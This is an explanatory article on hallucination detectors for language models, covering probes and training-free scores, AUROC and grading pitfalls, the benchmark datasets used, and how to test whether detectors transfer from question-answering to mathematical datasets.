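# How well hallucination detectors transfer between question-answering and mathematical datasets

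## What a hallucination detector is and how it is scored

A hallucination detector is a procedure that scores each of a language model's answers, with a higher score meaning the answer is more likely to be wrong. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write false answers as fluently as true ones, so a reader who does not already know the answer often cannot tell whether the model is right. With a reliable score, a developer could withhold doubtful answers, flag them, or look the question up instead. Some detectors need only the model itself. Others are small classifiers that researchers train on answers already marked right or wrong, usually from a single dataset of, for example, trivia questions or school mathematics. These classifiers tend to do well on new questions from the same dataset. Testing them on other kinds of questions shows whether they still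 work there and provides evidence about what they measure.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token gives the same answer on every run. The software can also pick at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so that the answers vary. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

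The model computes those probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers. Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 of them. For every token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 2-7B. An answer of 20 tokens therefore produces 640 hidden states, and anyone building a detector has to choose which to use. Most studies use the last token of the answer, or the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* for using the token that contains the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Reading hidden states requires access to the inside of the model, so the experiments almost always use open models of modest size.

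### When an answer counts as a hallucination

A question-answering dataset pairs each question with a reference answer. The researcher asks the model each question, records its answer and compares it with the reference. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) write the result as a triple of the question, the model's answer and a label *y*, which is 1 if the answer disagrees with the reference and 0 if it agrees. A few hundred or a few thousand triples make a labelled dataset. The labels apply only to the model that gave the answers, since another model will get different questions wrong.

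Here, a hallucination is any answer that disagrees with the reference. An invented date and a slip in long division both count, whatever happened inside the model. Orgad and colleagues also use the word for any error, and note that an earlier survey counted 31 different frameworks for hallucination. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) singles out a narrower class called confabulations. These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so a new random seed may produce a different one. *D-Score* (2026) instead counts claims that the model's internal knowledge does not support. That definition would include a correct lucky guess and exclude a common misconception that the model reproduces with full confidence.

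Studies differ in how they decide whether an answer matches the reference. One common method is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. The answer counts as correct if its score is above a cut-off. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets the cut-off at 0.5, while *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) follows other work in setting it at 0.3, so an answer that scores 0.4 is a hallucination in the first study and correct in the second. The usual alternative is to have a second language model judge whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. *The Illusion of Progress* compared both methods with human graders on 200 answers and found agreement of 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L, though the sample deliberately included many answers on which the methods conflicted, which probably widens the gap. Studies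 also differ on refusals, which Orgad and colleagues exclude and *The Illusion of Progress* counts as hallucinations.

### Detectors that need no labels

Training-free detectors use no labelled examples, and they serve as the baselines that a trained detector has to beat.

Perplexity is the cheapest. In the form that Chen and colleagues give, it is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens,

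$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where *x* is the question, $y_t$ the token at position *t* and *T* the number of tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.40. (Textbooks define perplexity as the exponential of this number, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.) Its weakness is that a model may be sure of a fact and unsure how to phrase it, and perplexity rises in both cases.

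Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, avoids the phrasing problem by sampling about ten answers to the same question and grouping those that mean the same. Another language model judges whether two answers logically imply each other, and if they do, they go into the same group. The score is the entropy of the groups, $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$, where $p(c)$ is, in the simplest version, the share of answers in group *c*. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" score 0; seven for Paris, two for Lyon and one for Rome score 0.80; ten different cities score 2.30. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method cannot detect consistent mistakes, because ten repetitions of the same misconception also score 0.

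EigenScore, proposed by Chen and colleagues, measures the same kind of disagreement using the model's hidden states instead of the text of the answers. It takes the middle-layer hidden state of the last token in each of ten answers, computes the covariance matrix of the ten vectors, and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues, after adding a small constant to keep the logarithms finite. If the answers are alike, the vectors are nearly identical, so most eigenvalues are close to zero and the score is low.

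The remaining baseline is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with one of its own answers and measured the probability it gave to the answer being true, which they call P(True). One minus P(True) serves as a hallucination score. Showing the model several of its other answers first improved the result. In a cruder variant, which Deng and colleagues include as a baseline, the model states its confidence in words.

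### Trained detectors

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts whether the answer is correct. The language model itself stays as it is. In the plainest version, the linear probe, each entry of the hidden state *h* gets a weight, and the score is the weighted sum plus a constant, $\theta^\top h + b$. The standard way of choosing the weights is logistic regression, which Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, use as well. With $s_i$ for the score of the *i*-th labelled answer, it picks the θ and *b* that minimise

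$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln\bigl(1+\exp(-y_i s_i)\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Here *N* is the number of labelled answers, and $y_i$ is +1 for a hallucinated answer and −1 for a correct one. (Azizian and colleagues use the opposite signs, which only flips the sign of the score.) A hallucinated answer with a score of +3 adds 0.05 to the sum, and one with a score of −3 adds 3.05, so confident mistakes affect the fit most. The last term penalises large weights, which is necessary because there are thousands of weights and there may be few examples. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a probe of this type with 400 examples per dataset.

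The probe defines a flat boundary in the space of hidden states, with hallucinated answers on one side and correct answers on the other, and θ is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Azizian and colleagues use "the geometry of truth" to refer to the hypothesis that a single boundary of this kind separates true from false.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, do without the optimisation. Their mass-mean probe averages the hidden states of each class and takes the difference of the two averages as its direction:

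$$\theta = \mu_{\text{hallucinated}} - \mu_{\text{correct}} .$$

The simpler mass-mean probe is preferred because logistic regression can exploit patterns in the training data that don't hold on other datasets. Suppose, as an invented example, that hidden states had only two entries. Whether an answer is hallucinated moves the first entry up or down by 1, while the answer's length adds the same amount to both. The class averages differ only in the first entry, so the mass-mean probe uses that entry alone, including the noise from length. Logistic regression learns to subtract the second entry from the first, which cancels length exactly and separates the classes perfectly. It therefore does better on more data of the same kind, but on a dataset where the second entry varies for some other reason, the subtraction adds that variation as noise. Marks and Tegmark offer a corrected mass-mean probe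 that multiplies the direction by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. This also subtracts the second entry, but they intend it for test data from the same distribution as the training data. A later paper, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), similarly distinguishes probes that presuppose a geometric structure from those that only fit the labels.

SAPLMA fits the labels with a more flexible instrument. The name stands for Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations, and it comes from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*. It is a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a final unit that puts out a number between 0 and 1. For a model such as Llama 2-7B that makes about 1.1 million adjustable weights, against some 4,100 for a linear probe. Azaria and Mitchell tried the states of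 five layers, from the middle of the model to the last, and trained the network for five passes through the data. Their examples were short statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and the output was the probability that a statement is true. Deng and colleagues train the same kind of network on question-answer pairs, with 1 for a hallucination, by minimising the average of

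$$-\left[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\right],$$

where *p* is the network's output. This is the logistic-regression loss in another notation. What changes is the boundary, which may now bend.

A network with so many weights might simply memorise its training data. Azaria and Mitchell tested this by training the network on randomly shuffled labels. It reached 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels. The network was therefore picking up some pattern in the hidden states, but that pattern could be truth or anything else that correlates with the labels.

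Unlike all of these, the semantic entropy probe learns to predict whether the semantic entropy of a model's answers is high or low. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) first let the model answer a question normally and store one hidden state. They then sample ten more answers at high temperature, group them by meaning and compute the semantic entropy. They divide the entropies into high and low classes, choosing the cut-off that keeps the values within each class as close together as possible, and train a logistic regression to predict the class from the stored hidden state. Training requires no reference answers, and the trained probe needs only one answer where semantic entropy needs ten. Kossen and colleagues argue that uncertainty is a property of the model and should be easier to read from its hidden states than correctness, which depends on facts outside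 it. However, a probe that imitates semantic entropy is unlikely to catch the consistent errors that semantic entropy misses.

### AUROC

Nearly every study reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of hallucinations a detector catches against the share of correct answers it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for flagging an answer varies. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score correct answers higher than hallucinated ones.

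Take three hallucinated answers with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct ones with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. The answers at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all three correct answers, which makes six wins. The one at 0.4 outscores two and loses to the correct answer at 0.6. Eight wins out of nine give an AUROC of 0.89. (A tie would count as half a win.)

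AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all six scores are divided by ten, the AUROC is still 0.89, but a cut-off of 0.5, which used to catch two of the three hallucinations, now catches none. Azaria and Mitchell had a similar problem when they tested SAPLMA on 245 sentences written by the model OPT-6.7B. Using layer 28, SAPLMA reached an AUROC of 0.76, but it labelled only 64% of the sentences correctly at a cut-off of 0.5 because it passed too many of them as true. They then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cut-off, about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%. Choosing that cut-off required labelled examples from the data under test, which someone applying a detector to new material may not have.

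A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are hallucinated. Kadavath and colleagues note that AUROC is "indifferent to calibration" and sometimes also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and label. Lower is better, and a constant guess of 0.5 scores 0.25. The six scores above have a Brier score of 0.16. Dividing them by ten raises it to 0.44, which is worse than the constant guess, but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

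AUROC also does not depend on how common hallucinations are. If each of the three correct answers were replaced by a hundred copies, AUROC would stay the same, but the cut-off of 0.5 would now flag 100 correct answers and two hallucinated ones, so 98% of the alarms would be false. *The Illusion of Progress* therefore adds the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the proportion of hallucinated answers.

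A detector's evaluation score is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, the same paper found that perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct when ROUGE-L graded the answers, but 0.58 when a language model graded them.

### What a high score leaves open

Probes can score very well on the dataset they were trained on. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, Orgad and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each dataset, using the exact answer token, and report an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia questions and 0.92 on mathematics questions. Averaging the model's raw token scores gave 0.60 and 0.55.

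A probe can have a high AUROC without having found a marker of truth in the hidden states. Suppose half the questions in a dataset concern sport, where the model gets 80% wrong, and half concern geography, where it gets 20% wrong. A probe that recognises only whether a question is about sport has an AUROC of 0.80, even though it cannot tell a right answer about sport from a wrong one.

Kossen and colleagues' probe for Llama-2-7B predicted semantic entropy remarkably well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even from early layers. They suspect that it relied on the form of the questions. Many call for a yes or a no, which leaves little room for answers to differ in meaning, so recognising such questions would have been nearly enough to predict their entropy. *The Illusion of Progress* similarly found that answer length alone often detects hallucinations about as well as elaborate detectors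 do.

Testing the probe on a different kind of dataset might show whether it has learned a marker of truth or only a shortcut, such as flagging answers about sport. The shortcut should stop working there, while a marker of truth, if the probe has one, should still work. More test questions from the same dataset cannot show this, because questions about sport are as error-prone in the test half as in the training half.

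## The datasets and what counts as a hallucination in each

Most of the datasets in these tests are general benchmarks built to measure what language models know and how well they reason. Wrong answers have different causes in different benchmarks. The model may have lacked a fact, misread a passage, guessed wrong on a multiple-choice question or made a calculation error, and a detector that has learned to spot one of these failures may miss another.

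| Dataset | What the model gets | Reference answer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | a trivia question | a name or short phrase | 95,000 questions |
| Natural Questions | a question typed into Google | a short phrase | over 300,000 questions |
| SimpleQA | a question about a little-known fact | a short phrase | 4,326 questions |
| CommonsenseQA | a question and five options | one option | 12,102 questions |
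| CoQA | a passage and a question from a conversation about it | a short phrase | 127,000 questions |
| SQuAD | a passage and a question | words from the passage | over 100,000 questions |
| Belebele | a passage, a question and four options | one option | 122 language variants |
| SVAMP | a short arithmetic story | one number | about 1,000 problems |
| GSM8K | an arithmetic story with several steps | one number | about 8,000 problems |
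| MATH | a competition problem | a number or expression | 12,500 problems |

### Trivia and factual recall

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical TriviaQA question, "What is the collective name of the four holy books of the Hindu religion?" The model has to produce "the Vedas" from memory. TriviaQA comes with about six evidence documents per question, but Deng and colleagues withhold them from the model to test only recall. A model that does not know the answer usually still names something of the right type. *TDGNet* (2026) lists wrong people, places and years as the common errors in open-ended factual answers.

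Papers that report results on Natural Questions can be testing either recall or reading, depending on whether they give the model the source text. In NQ-Open, the model gets only the question. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) also supplies the Wikipedia passage that contains the answer and asks for the short answer within it, so an error means that the model mishandled text it was given.

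In 2024, OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. Its grader labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Hallucination studies usually have only two labels, so researchers must decide how to label "I don't know". Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues count it as wrong, as does *The Illusion of Progress*. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts it as truthful. If a model gets 60 questions right and 25 wrong and declines to answer 15, its hallucination rate is 40% under the first rule and 25% under the second. Orgad and colleagues drop refusals, which would make the rate 29%.

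The rule for what counts as a hallucination can also change a detector's measured performance. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues scored questions with a probe, those that the model later answered with "I don't know" clustered at the extreme end of the scale, where the probe predicts failure. Counting these answers as errors probably adds cases that are easy for the detector.

### Commonsense questions and lucky guesses

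CommonsenseQA asks questions about everyday knowledge, each with five options. An invented example would ask where to keep milk fresh and offer a cupboard, a refrigerator, an oven, a garage and a bathtub. The wrong options in real questions are harder to rule out, and an error often means the model chose the second-best of two plausible answers.

Multiple-choice questions let a model answer correctly by guessing. Suppose a model reliably answers 60% of the items correctly and picks at random among five options on the rest. It gets a fifth of the remaining 40% right, which brings its accuracy to 68%. About 12% of its correct answers (8 in 68) are therefore lucky guesses. The dataset labels them truthful even though the model produced them the same way as its wrong guesses.

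This limits the AUROC a detector can achieve. A detector that could always tell whether the model knew the answer would rank every wrong answer above every correct answer the model knew, but it could only tie wrong guesses with lucky ones. Its AUROC would be 0.88 plus half of 0.12, or 0.94. The limit is lower for weaker models. A model that knows 20% of the items gets 36% right, almost half of them by luck, and the best possible AUROC falls to 0.78. Models that can rule out some of the options guess right more often, so luck accounts for a larger share of their correct answers.

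Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid multiple-choice datasets because a model can guess the right answer by chance, which almost never happens in open trivia. Some of their questions have a limited set of possible answers, such as countries or years, but they consider these sets broad enough to make guessing negligible. That seems optimistic for their dataset on which country won an Olympic gold medal, because a model that always answered "United States" would be right far more often than one time in 200.

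### Reading comprehension

In CoQA, SQuAD and Belebele, each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, so the model doesn't need to recall it from memory. For example, if a passage says that Ana reached Lisbon on Tuesday and flew to Porto the next day, a model that says she flew to Porto on Tuesday has misread the passage.

The reference answer follows the passage even when the passage is out of date. If an old article gives a city's population as 400,000 and the model answers with the current figure of 450,000, the dataset counts the answer as a hallucination although it is true. A detector that tracked real-world truth would be marked wrong in this case.

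SQuAD, CoQA and Belebele also differ in their questions and answer formats. SQuAD's reference answers are words copied from the passage, and its second version adds questions that the passage does not answer. The correct response to those questions is to say that there is no answer, so a rule that treats every refusal as an error would mark it wrong. CoQA's questions come from conversations, and a later question often makes sense only after the earlier ones. Belebele offers four options per question, so a model can guess correctly. If it knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random, about 14% of its correct answers will be lucky guesses.

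### Word problems and competition mathematics

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find how many she sold altogether. The correct answer is 48 + 24 = 72. The problem contains all the facts the model needs, but the model can still halve the wrong number, add incorrectly, or stop after the first step and answer 24.

SVAMP problems are shorter, but they are designed to defeat the shortcuts that worked on earlier collections. A problem in this style might put 5 red and 7 blue marbles in a jar, remove 4 blue ones and ask how many blue ones remain. A model that combines all the numbers gets it wrong. MATH takes its problems from school competitions and covers subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory. A simple problem of this type might ask for the probability of exactly two heads in four tosses of a fair coin,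 which is 3/8. Harder problems require choosing an approach as well as calculating, so a model may fail because it chose the wrong approach.

Graders normally check only the final answer, as Deng and colleagues do for MATH, although the dataset includes full solutions. A solution with two errors that cancel out is then labeled correct, and one with a single error after twenty sound steps is labeled a hallucination. If a detector reads only one hidden state, at the end of the answer, the mistake may be hundreds of tokens earlier.

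The prompt also affects what kinds of errors count as hallucinations. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models on GSM8K without prompting them to reason, and accuracy ranged from 10.7% to 44.3%. Llama 3.3 70B reached only 36.3%, though models of that size normally solve most of GSM8K when they write out their working. Many of the errors were therefore probably failures to solve the problem without written steps, rather than slips in a written calculation.

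### The six-dataset benchmark and other mixes

Deng and colleagues combined TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA, Belebele, CoQA, MATH and SVAMP into a benchmark for testing detectors across domains. They drew 2,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions from each dataset except SVAMP, using a fixed random seed so that others can draw the same ones. SVAMP is too small for that, so they split all of it 70/30, into about 700 training problems and 300 test problems. Equal training sizes keep a detector from doing better just because its source dataset is larger, though a detector trained on SVAMP is still at a disadvantage.

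The CommonsenseQA sample keeps the correct options balanced, and the MATH sample covers every subject. The Belebele sample includes all the languages written in Latin script, with roughly equal numbers from each. Restricting it to Latin script keeps the writing system the same across datasets. Because it includes so many languages, some errors on Belebele probably come from the model's weak grasp of the language and have little to do with the passage.

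Deng and colleagues split each CoQA conversation into separate pairs of a passage and a question, and made sure that no passage appeared in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, a detector could recognise a difficult passage from training and flag answers to questions about it. But a question such as "And what happened then?" loses its meaning without the earlier turns, so some wrong answers may be due to the missing conversation.

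Two versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two of Qwen3 (8 and 14 billion) answered the questions. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the question and the reference, and marked whether the answer contradicted or departed from the reference. The four models sampled their answers at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6, so a second run could change some of the labels.

Other papers from 2026 use much the same stock of datasets in different combinations:

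- *TDGNet* joins TriviaQA, Natural Questions, CommonsenseQA and a mathematics set with HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.
- Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use eight datasets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, CoQA, SQuAD, SVAMP, GSM8K, the biomedical BioASQ, and DROP, where the model has to count or calculate with figures from a passage. They leave out multiple choice because their detector needs more than one or two tokens to work with.
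- *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses TriviaQA, GSM8K and DROP.
- *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) uses TriviaQA, NQ-Open, CoQA and the science questions of SciQ.
- Deng and colleagues in *CHORD* go beyond question answering. Their seven datasets include TriviaQA, CoQA and GSM8K, but also programming tasks and tasks for AI agents.

All of these mixes include TriviaQA, but only the first and the six-dataset benchmark include CommonsenseQA. A claim that a detector works "across datasets" may cover mathematics and programming in one paper and only factual and reading questions in another.

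### How graders disagree

Each answer format is traditionally graded in its own way. For trivia, a program can compare the answer with a list of accepted names, or aliases. If the list contains "Vedas" and "the Vedas", the program would still reject "the Vedic scriptures". For mathematics, the program has to extract a number from the answer. If it takes the last one, it reads "Natalia sold 72 clips, 24 of them in May" as 24 and marks a correct answer wrong. It also has to treat 3/8, 6/16 and 0.375 as equal.

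Word-overlap measures don't need a complete list of accepted answers, but they mislabel some answers. ROUGE-L is $2PR/(P+R)$, where *P* is the share of the answer's words that match the reference in order and *R* is the share of the reference's words that match the answer. If the reference is "Vedas" and the model answers "the four Vedas of Hinduism", *P* is 1/5, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.33. This correct answer passes at the cut-off of 0.3 that *The Illusion of Progress* uses but fails at 0.5. If the reference is "the 1948 Summer Olympics" and the model answers "the 1952 Summer Olympics", three of the four words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.75 and passes at both cut-offs.

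A language model acting as judge handles most of these cases. Villani and colleagues told their judge to be lenient about formatting and strict about facts. But judges also make mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress* compared a judge and ROUGE-L with human ratings on a sample that included many disputed answers. Of the answers the judge marked as hallucinations, people considered 74% wrong, compared with 40% for ROUGE-L. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, so most of their errors were false alarms.

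Judges may also differ in strictness. Villani and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano to grade the open models and GPT-5.4 to grade the models they reached through an online service, so some of the difference in error rates between the two groups could come from the judges.

Human labels can also be disputed. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) compared the human labels in several summarisation datasets with those of a GPT and a Gemini model. On about 9% of the examples, the two models agreed with each other but not with the human label. People then reviewed these conflicts and judged that 83% of them in one dataset and 73% in another contained a hallucination. It is often harder to judge whether a summary is faithful than whether a short answer is right, so question-answering datasets probably have a smaller share of disputed labels.

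Changing the grader along with the dataset can distort a measurement of transfer. If a researcher grades trivia by matching aliases and mathematics by comparing extracted numbers, a detector may lose accuracy between the two partly because different kinds of answers count as wrong. Deng and colleagues reduce this risk by using one judge for all six datasets.

### Error rates and saturated datasets

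Villani and colleagues tested ten models on their eight datasets and found hallucination rates from 4% to 78%, with a median of 27%. The lowest rates occurred on TriviaQA and CoQA and the highest on SVAMP and NQ-Open. A detector can exploit these differences without recognising any errors, as a later section explains. Low rates also leave very little to detect. At a rate of 4%, 500 answers include only 20 hallucinations, and each one accounts for a twentieth of the AUROC.

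Arithmetic datasets are especially likely to yield too few wrong answers for a precise AUROC, since strong models now solve nearly all of the problems. Villani and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of each AUROC by resampling the answers. For their detector on the 300 SVAMP problems, it is ±0.03 with Llama 3 8B and ±0.08 with the much stronger GPT-4.1. By the standard approximation for the error of an AUROC, ±0.08 corresponds to about 13 wrong answers. With that much uncertainty, the detector's AUROC of 0.55 for GPT-4.1 could reflect a useful signal or none at all. Models newer than GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025, are likely to make even fewer errors.

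A low error rate also leaves few hallucinations for training. If a model fails on 4% of the 700 SVAMP problems that Deng and colleagues set aside for training, a probe with thousands of weights has 28 hallucinated answers to learn from. Most experiments use small open models, partly because they make more mistakes and partly because their hidden states are accessible.

When a model makes few errors, the hallucination labels are also less reliable. Suppose a model solves 98% of 1,000 problems correctly, and 2% of the reference answers are wrong. The model makes about 20 real mistakes, and the grader marks about 20 of its correct answers as hallucinations, so about half of the hallucination labels are due to errors in the answer key.

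## Ways to test a detector on a dataset it has not seen

A transfer test trains a detector on one or more datasets and measures its AUROC on another. Tests differ in how many datasets they use for training, how closely those datasets resemble the test data, and how the researcher combines the AUROCs. The last choice matters because one common method gives a score of 0.75 to a detector that makes no ranking errors on any dataset.

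### The transfer matrix

The most complete design trains a detector on each dataset and tests it on all of them. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, applied it to six domains: general trivia (TriviaQA), law, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgement and code vulnerabilities. For each domain they asked a model 1,000 questions, labelled its answers and recorded how much each neuron in its feed-forward layers contributed. They then trained one logistic regression per domain, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and chose the penalty's strength by cross-validation within that domain. Each of the six classifiers was then tested on all six domains. They did this for five models, and the table gives the mean AUROCs.

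| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
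| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

Rows are sources and columns are targets, so 0.698 is the score of a classifier trained on law and tested on science. *ICR Probe* (2025) and Deng and colleagues lay out their heatmaps the same way. If $T_{ij}$ is the AUROC for source *i* and target *j*, and *D* is the number of datasets, the transfer gap is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i}T_{ii}-\frac{1}{D(D-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}T_{ij}.$$

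Here the diagonal averages 0.783 and the other 30 cells average 0.563, which gives a gap of 0.220.

Individual losses are best read down a column, which compares classifiers on the same test dataset. On code, the trivia classifier scores 0.510, which is 0.075 below the 0.585 of the classifier trained on code. The trivia classifier's score drops by 0.35 from its 0.861 on trivia, mostly because code is a harder target.

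The gap should always be reported with the off-diagonal mean, because the gap alone is a poor measure of a detector's quality. A detector that guesses at random on every dataset has a gap of zero. So does any training-free detector, because its scores don't depend on a source dataset, which makes all the rows of its matrix identical.

Averages across models can also hide scores below 0.5. Classifiers trained on code and tested on moral judgement had a mean score of 0.508 across five models, which is close to chance. But the score for one of those models, Nemotron-Mini-4B, was 0.210, meaning the classifier mostly ranked correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

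A detector's same-domain score, on the diagonal of the transfer table, has to come from answers it did not train on. Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers had between 322,000 and 917,000 neuron features available and at most 1,000 labelled answers per domain, so they could easily have memorised the training set. Testing on the same answers would have raised the same-domain scores and exaggerated the gap between them and the cross-domain scores.

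### Training on one dataset

The train-on-one protocol trains a detector on one dataset and tests it on each of the others. This gives one row of the matrix without its diagonal cell, usually reported as a single mean. The protocol suits a developer who has labelled one dataset, such as trivia questions, and wants to know how well the detector will work on other datasets.

Anyone interested in mathematics needs a detector's score on the individual mathematical dataset, because an average over several datasets can hide a weak result on one of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, Deng and colleagues' detector, SpikeScore, averages 0.858 over the other five datasets when they train it on CoQA. In their separate robustness tests of the same model, the detector trained on CoQA scored only 0.73 to 0.75 on MATH.

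Deng and colleagues call this protocol "leave-one-out", which is confusing because most readers will take that to mean training on all datasets but one. They instead train each trainable detector on one dataset and test it on the other five. To keep the comparison even, they average the training-free detectors' scores over the same five datasets. The column headed "TriviaQA" therefore shows results for the other five datasets and excludes scores on TriviaQA.

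Perplexity on Llama-3.2-3B shows how to read the table. Its entry under TriviaQA is the mean of its scores on the other five datasets:

$$\frac{0.6248+0.5739+0.5908+0.5833+0.5652}{5}=0.5876.$$

Deng and colleagues give the direct scores in a supplementary table, and the two sets of numbers run in exactly opposite orders.

| Dataset | Perplexity's score on this dataset | Entry in the main table |
|---|---|---|
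| TriviaQA | 0.6336 | 0.5876 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.6248 | 0.5893 |
| CoQA | 0.5908 | 0.5962 |
| MATH | 0.5833 | 0.5976 |
| Belebele | 0.5739 | 0.5995 |
| SVAMP | 0.5652 | 0.6013 |

Perplexity works best on TriviaQA, so removing that dataset gives the lowest mean. A reader who mistook the column headings for test datasets would conclude that perplexity works best on arithmetic, where it works worst.

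Kossen and colleagues describe their protocol in two incompatible ways. They write in the text that they train on one dataset and evaluate on all the others, but in a figure caption that they train on all tasks except the one they evaluate on. The two versions differ in the amount and variety of training data, so it matters which one produced the results.

### Leaving one dataset out

In a true leave-one-dataset-out protocol, the detector trains on every dataset but one and is tested on the one left out. Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used this protocol in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* with four datasets, TriviaQA, NQ-Open, the exam questions of MMLU and the hallucination benchmark HaluEval. It suits a developer who has labelled all the available datasets and now needs the detector to work on a new one. It can also show whether training on varied data helps, because a cue that works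 on only one training dataset is less useful to a detector that has to fit several.

If a detector improves when trained on several datasets instead of one, the cause could be the variety of the data or the larger number of examples. In the six-dataset benchmark, training on one dataset gives a detector 2,000 labelled answers (700 for SVAMP), while training on all but one gives it between 8,700 and 10,000. Telling the two explanations apart requires holding the amount of data fixed, for example by sampling 2,000 answers in total from the five training datasets.

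Mi and colleagues report macro F1 instead of AUROC. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinations the detector flags. Macro F1 averages the F1 for hallucinations with the F1 for correct answers. Unlike AUROC, macro F1 requires a cut-off, so figures from the two measures are not comparable.

The difficulty of this test depends on which datasets remain in the training data. TriviaQA and NQ-Open both contain questions that call for short facts from memory, so when one is held out, the detector can still train on a similar dataset. SAPLMA's macro F1 was 3 points lower on TriviaQA and 14 points lower on MMLU than when it was trained on the target dataset itself. This is consistent with the idea that similar training data helps, but the score also fell by 7 points on NQ-Open with TriviaQA in the training data, so similarity does not fully explain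 the results.

### Leaving out a whole domain

The same problem arises with mathematics. If a researcher holds out SVAMP but keeps MATH in the training data, the detector is still trained on thousands of labelled mathematical answers. It learns what a wrong calculation looks like in the hidden states, or at least what tends to go with one. The test then measures transfer from competition problems to arithmetic word problems.

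Suppose a probe has learned two unrelated cues. In trivia it responds to rare names, and in mathematics it responds to long workings, because harder problems take more steps and end in more errors. If SVAMP is held out but MATH is not, the second cue carries over and the probe scores well, even though it has learned nothing that trivia and mathematics have in common. If both mathematical datasets were held out, the probe would have only the rare-name cue, which is useless for arithmetic word problems.

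For the six-dataset benchmark, the stricter test is to train the detector on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA, Belebele and CoQA and report its scores on MATH and SVAMP separately. The reverse test is to train it on the two mathematical datasets and test it on the other four. It also helps to run the weaker test, which keeps MATH in the training data when testing on SVAMP, with the same number of training answers. If SVAMP scores are high with MATH in training and near 0.5 without it, the detector depended on having seen mathematics.

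Testing a detector on a new domain requires deciding which datasets belong to that domain. DROP combines reading with calculation, so a cautious experimenter would exclude it from training whether the target is reading or mathematics. Format can also define a domain. CommonsenseQA and Belebele cover different subjects but are both multiple choice, so a detector may carry over a cue that only works in that format.

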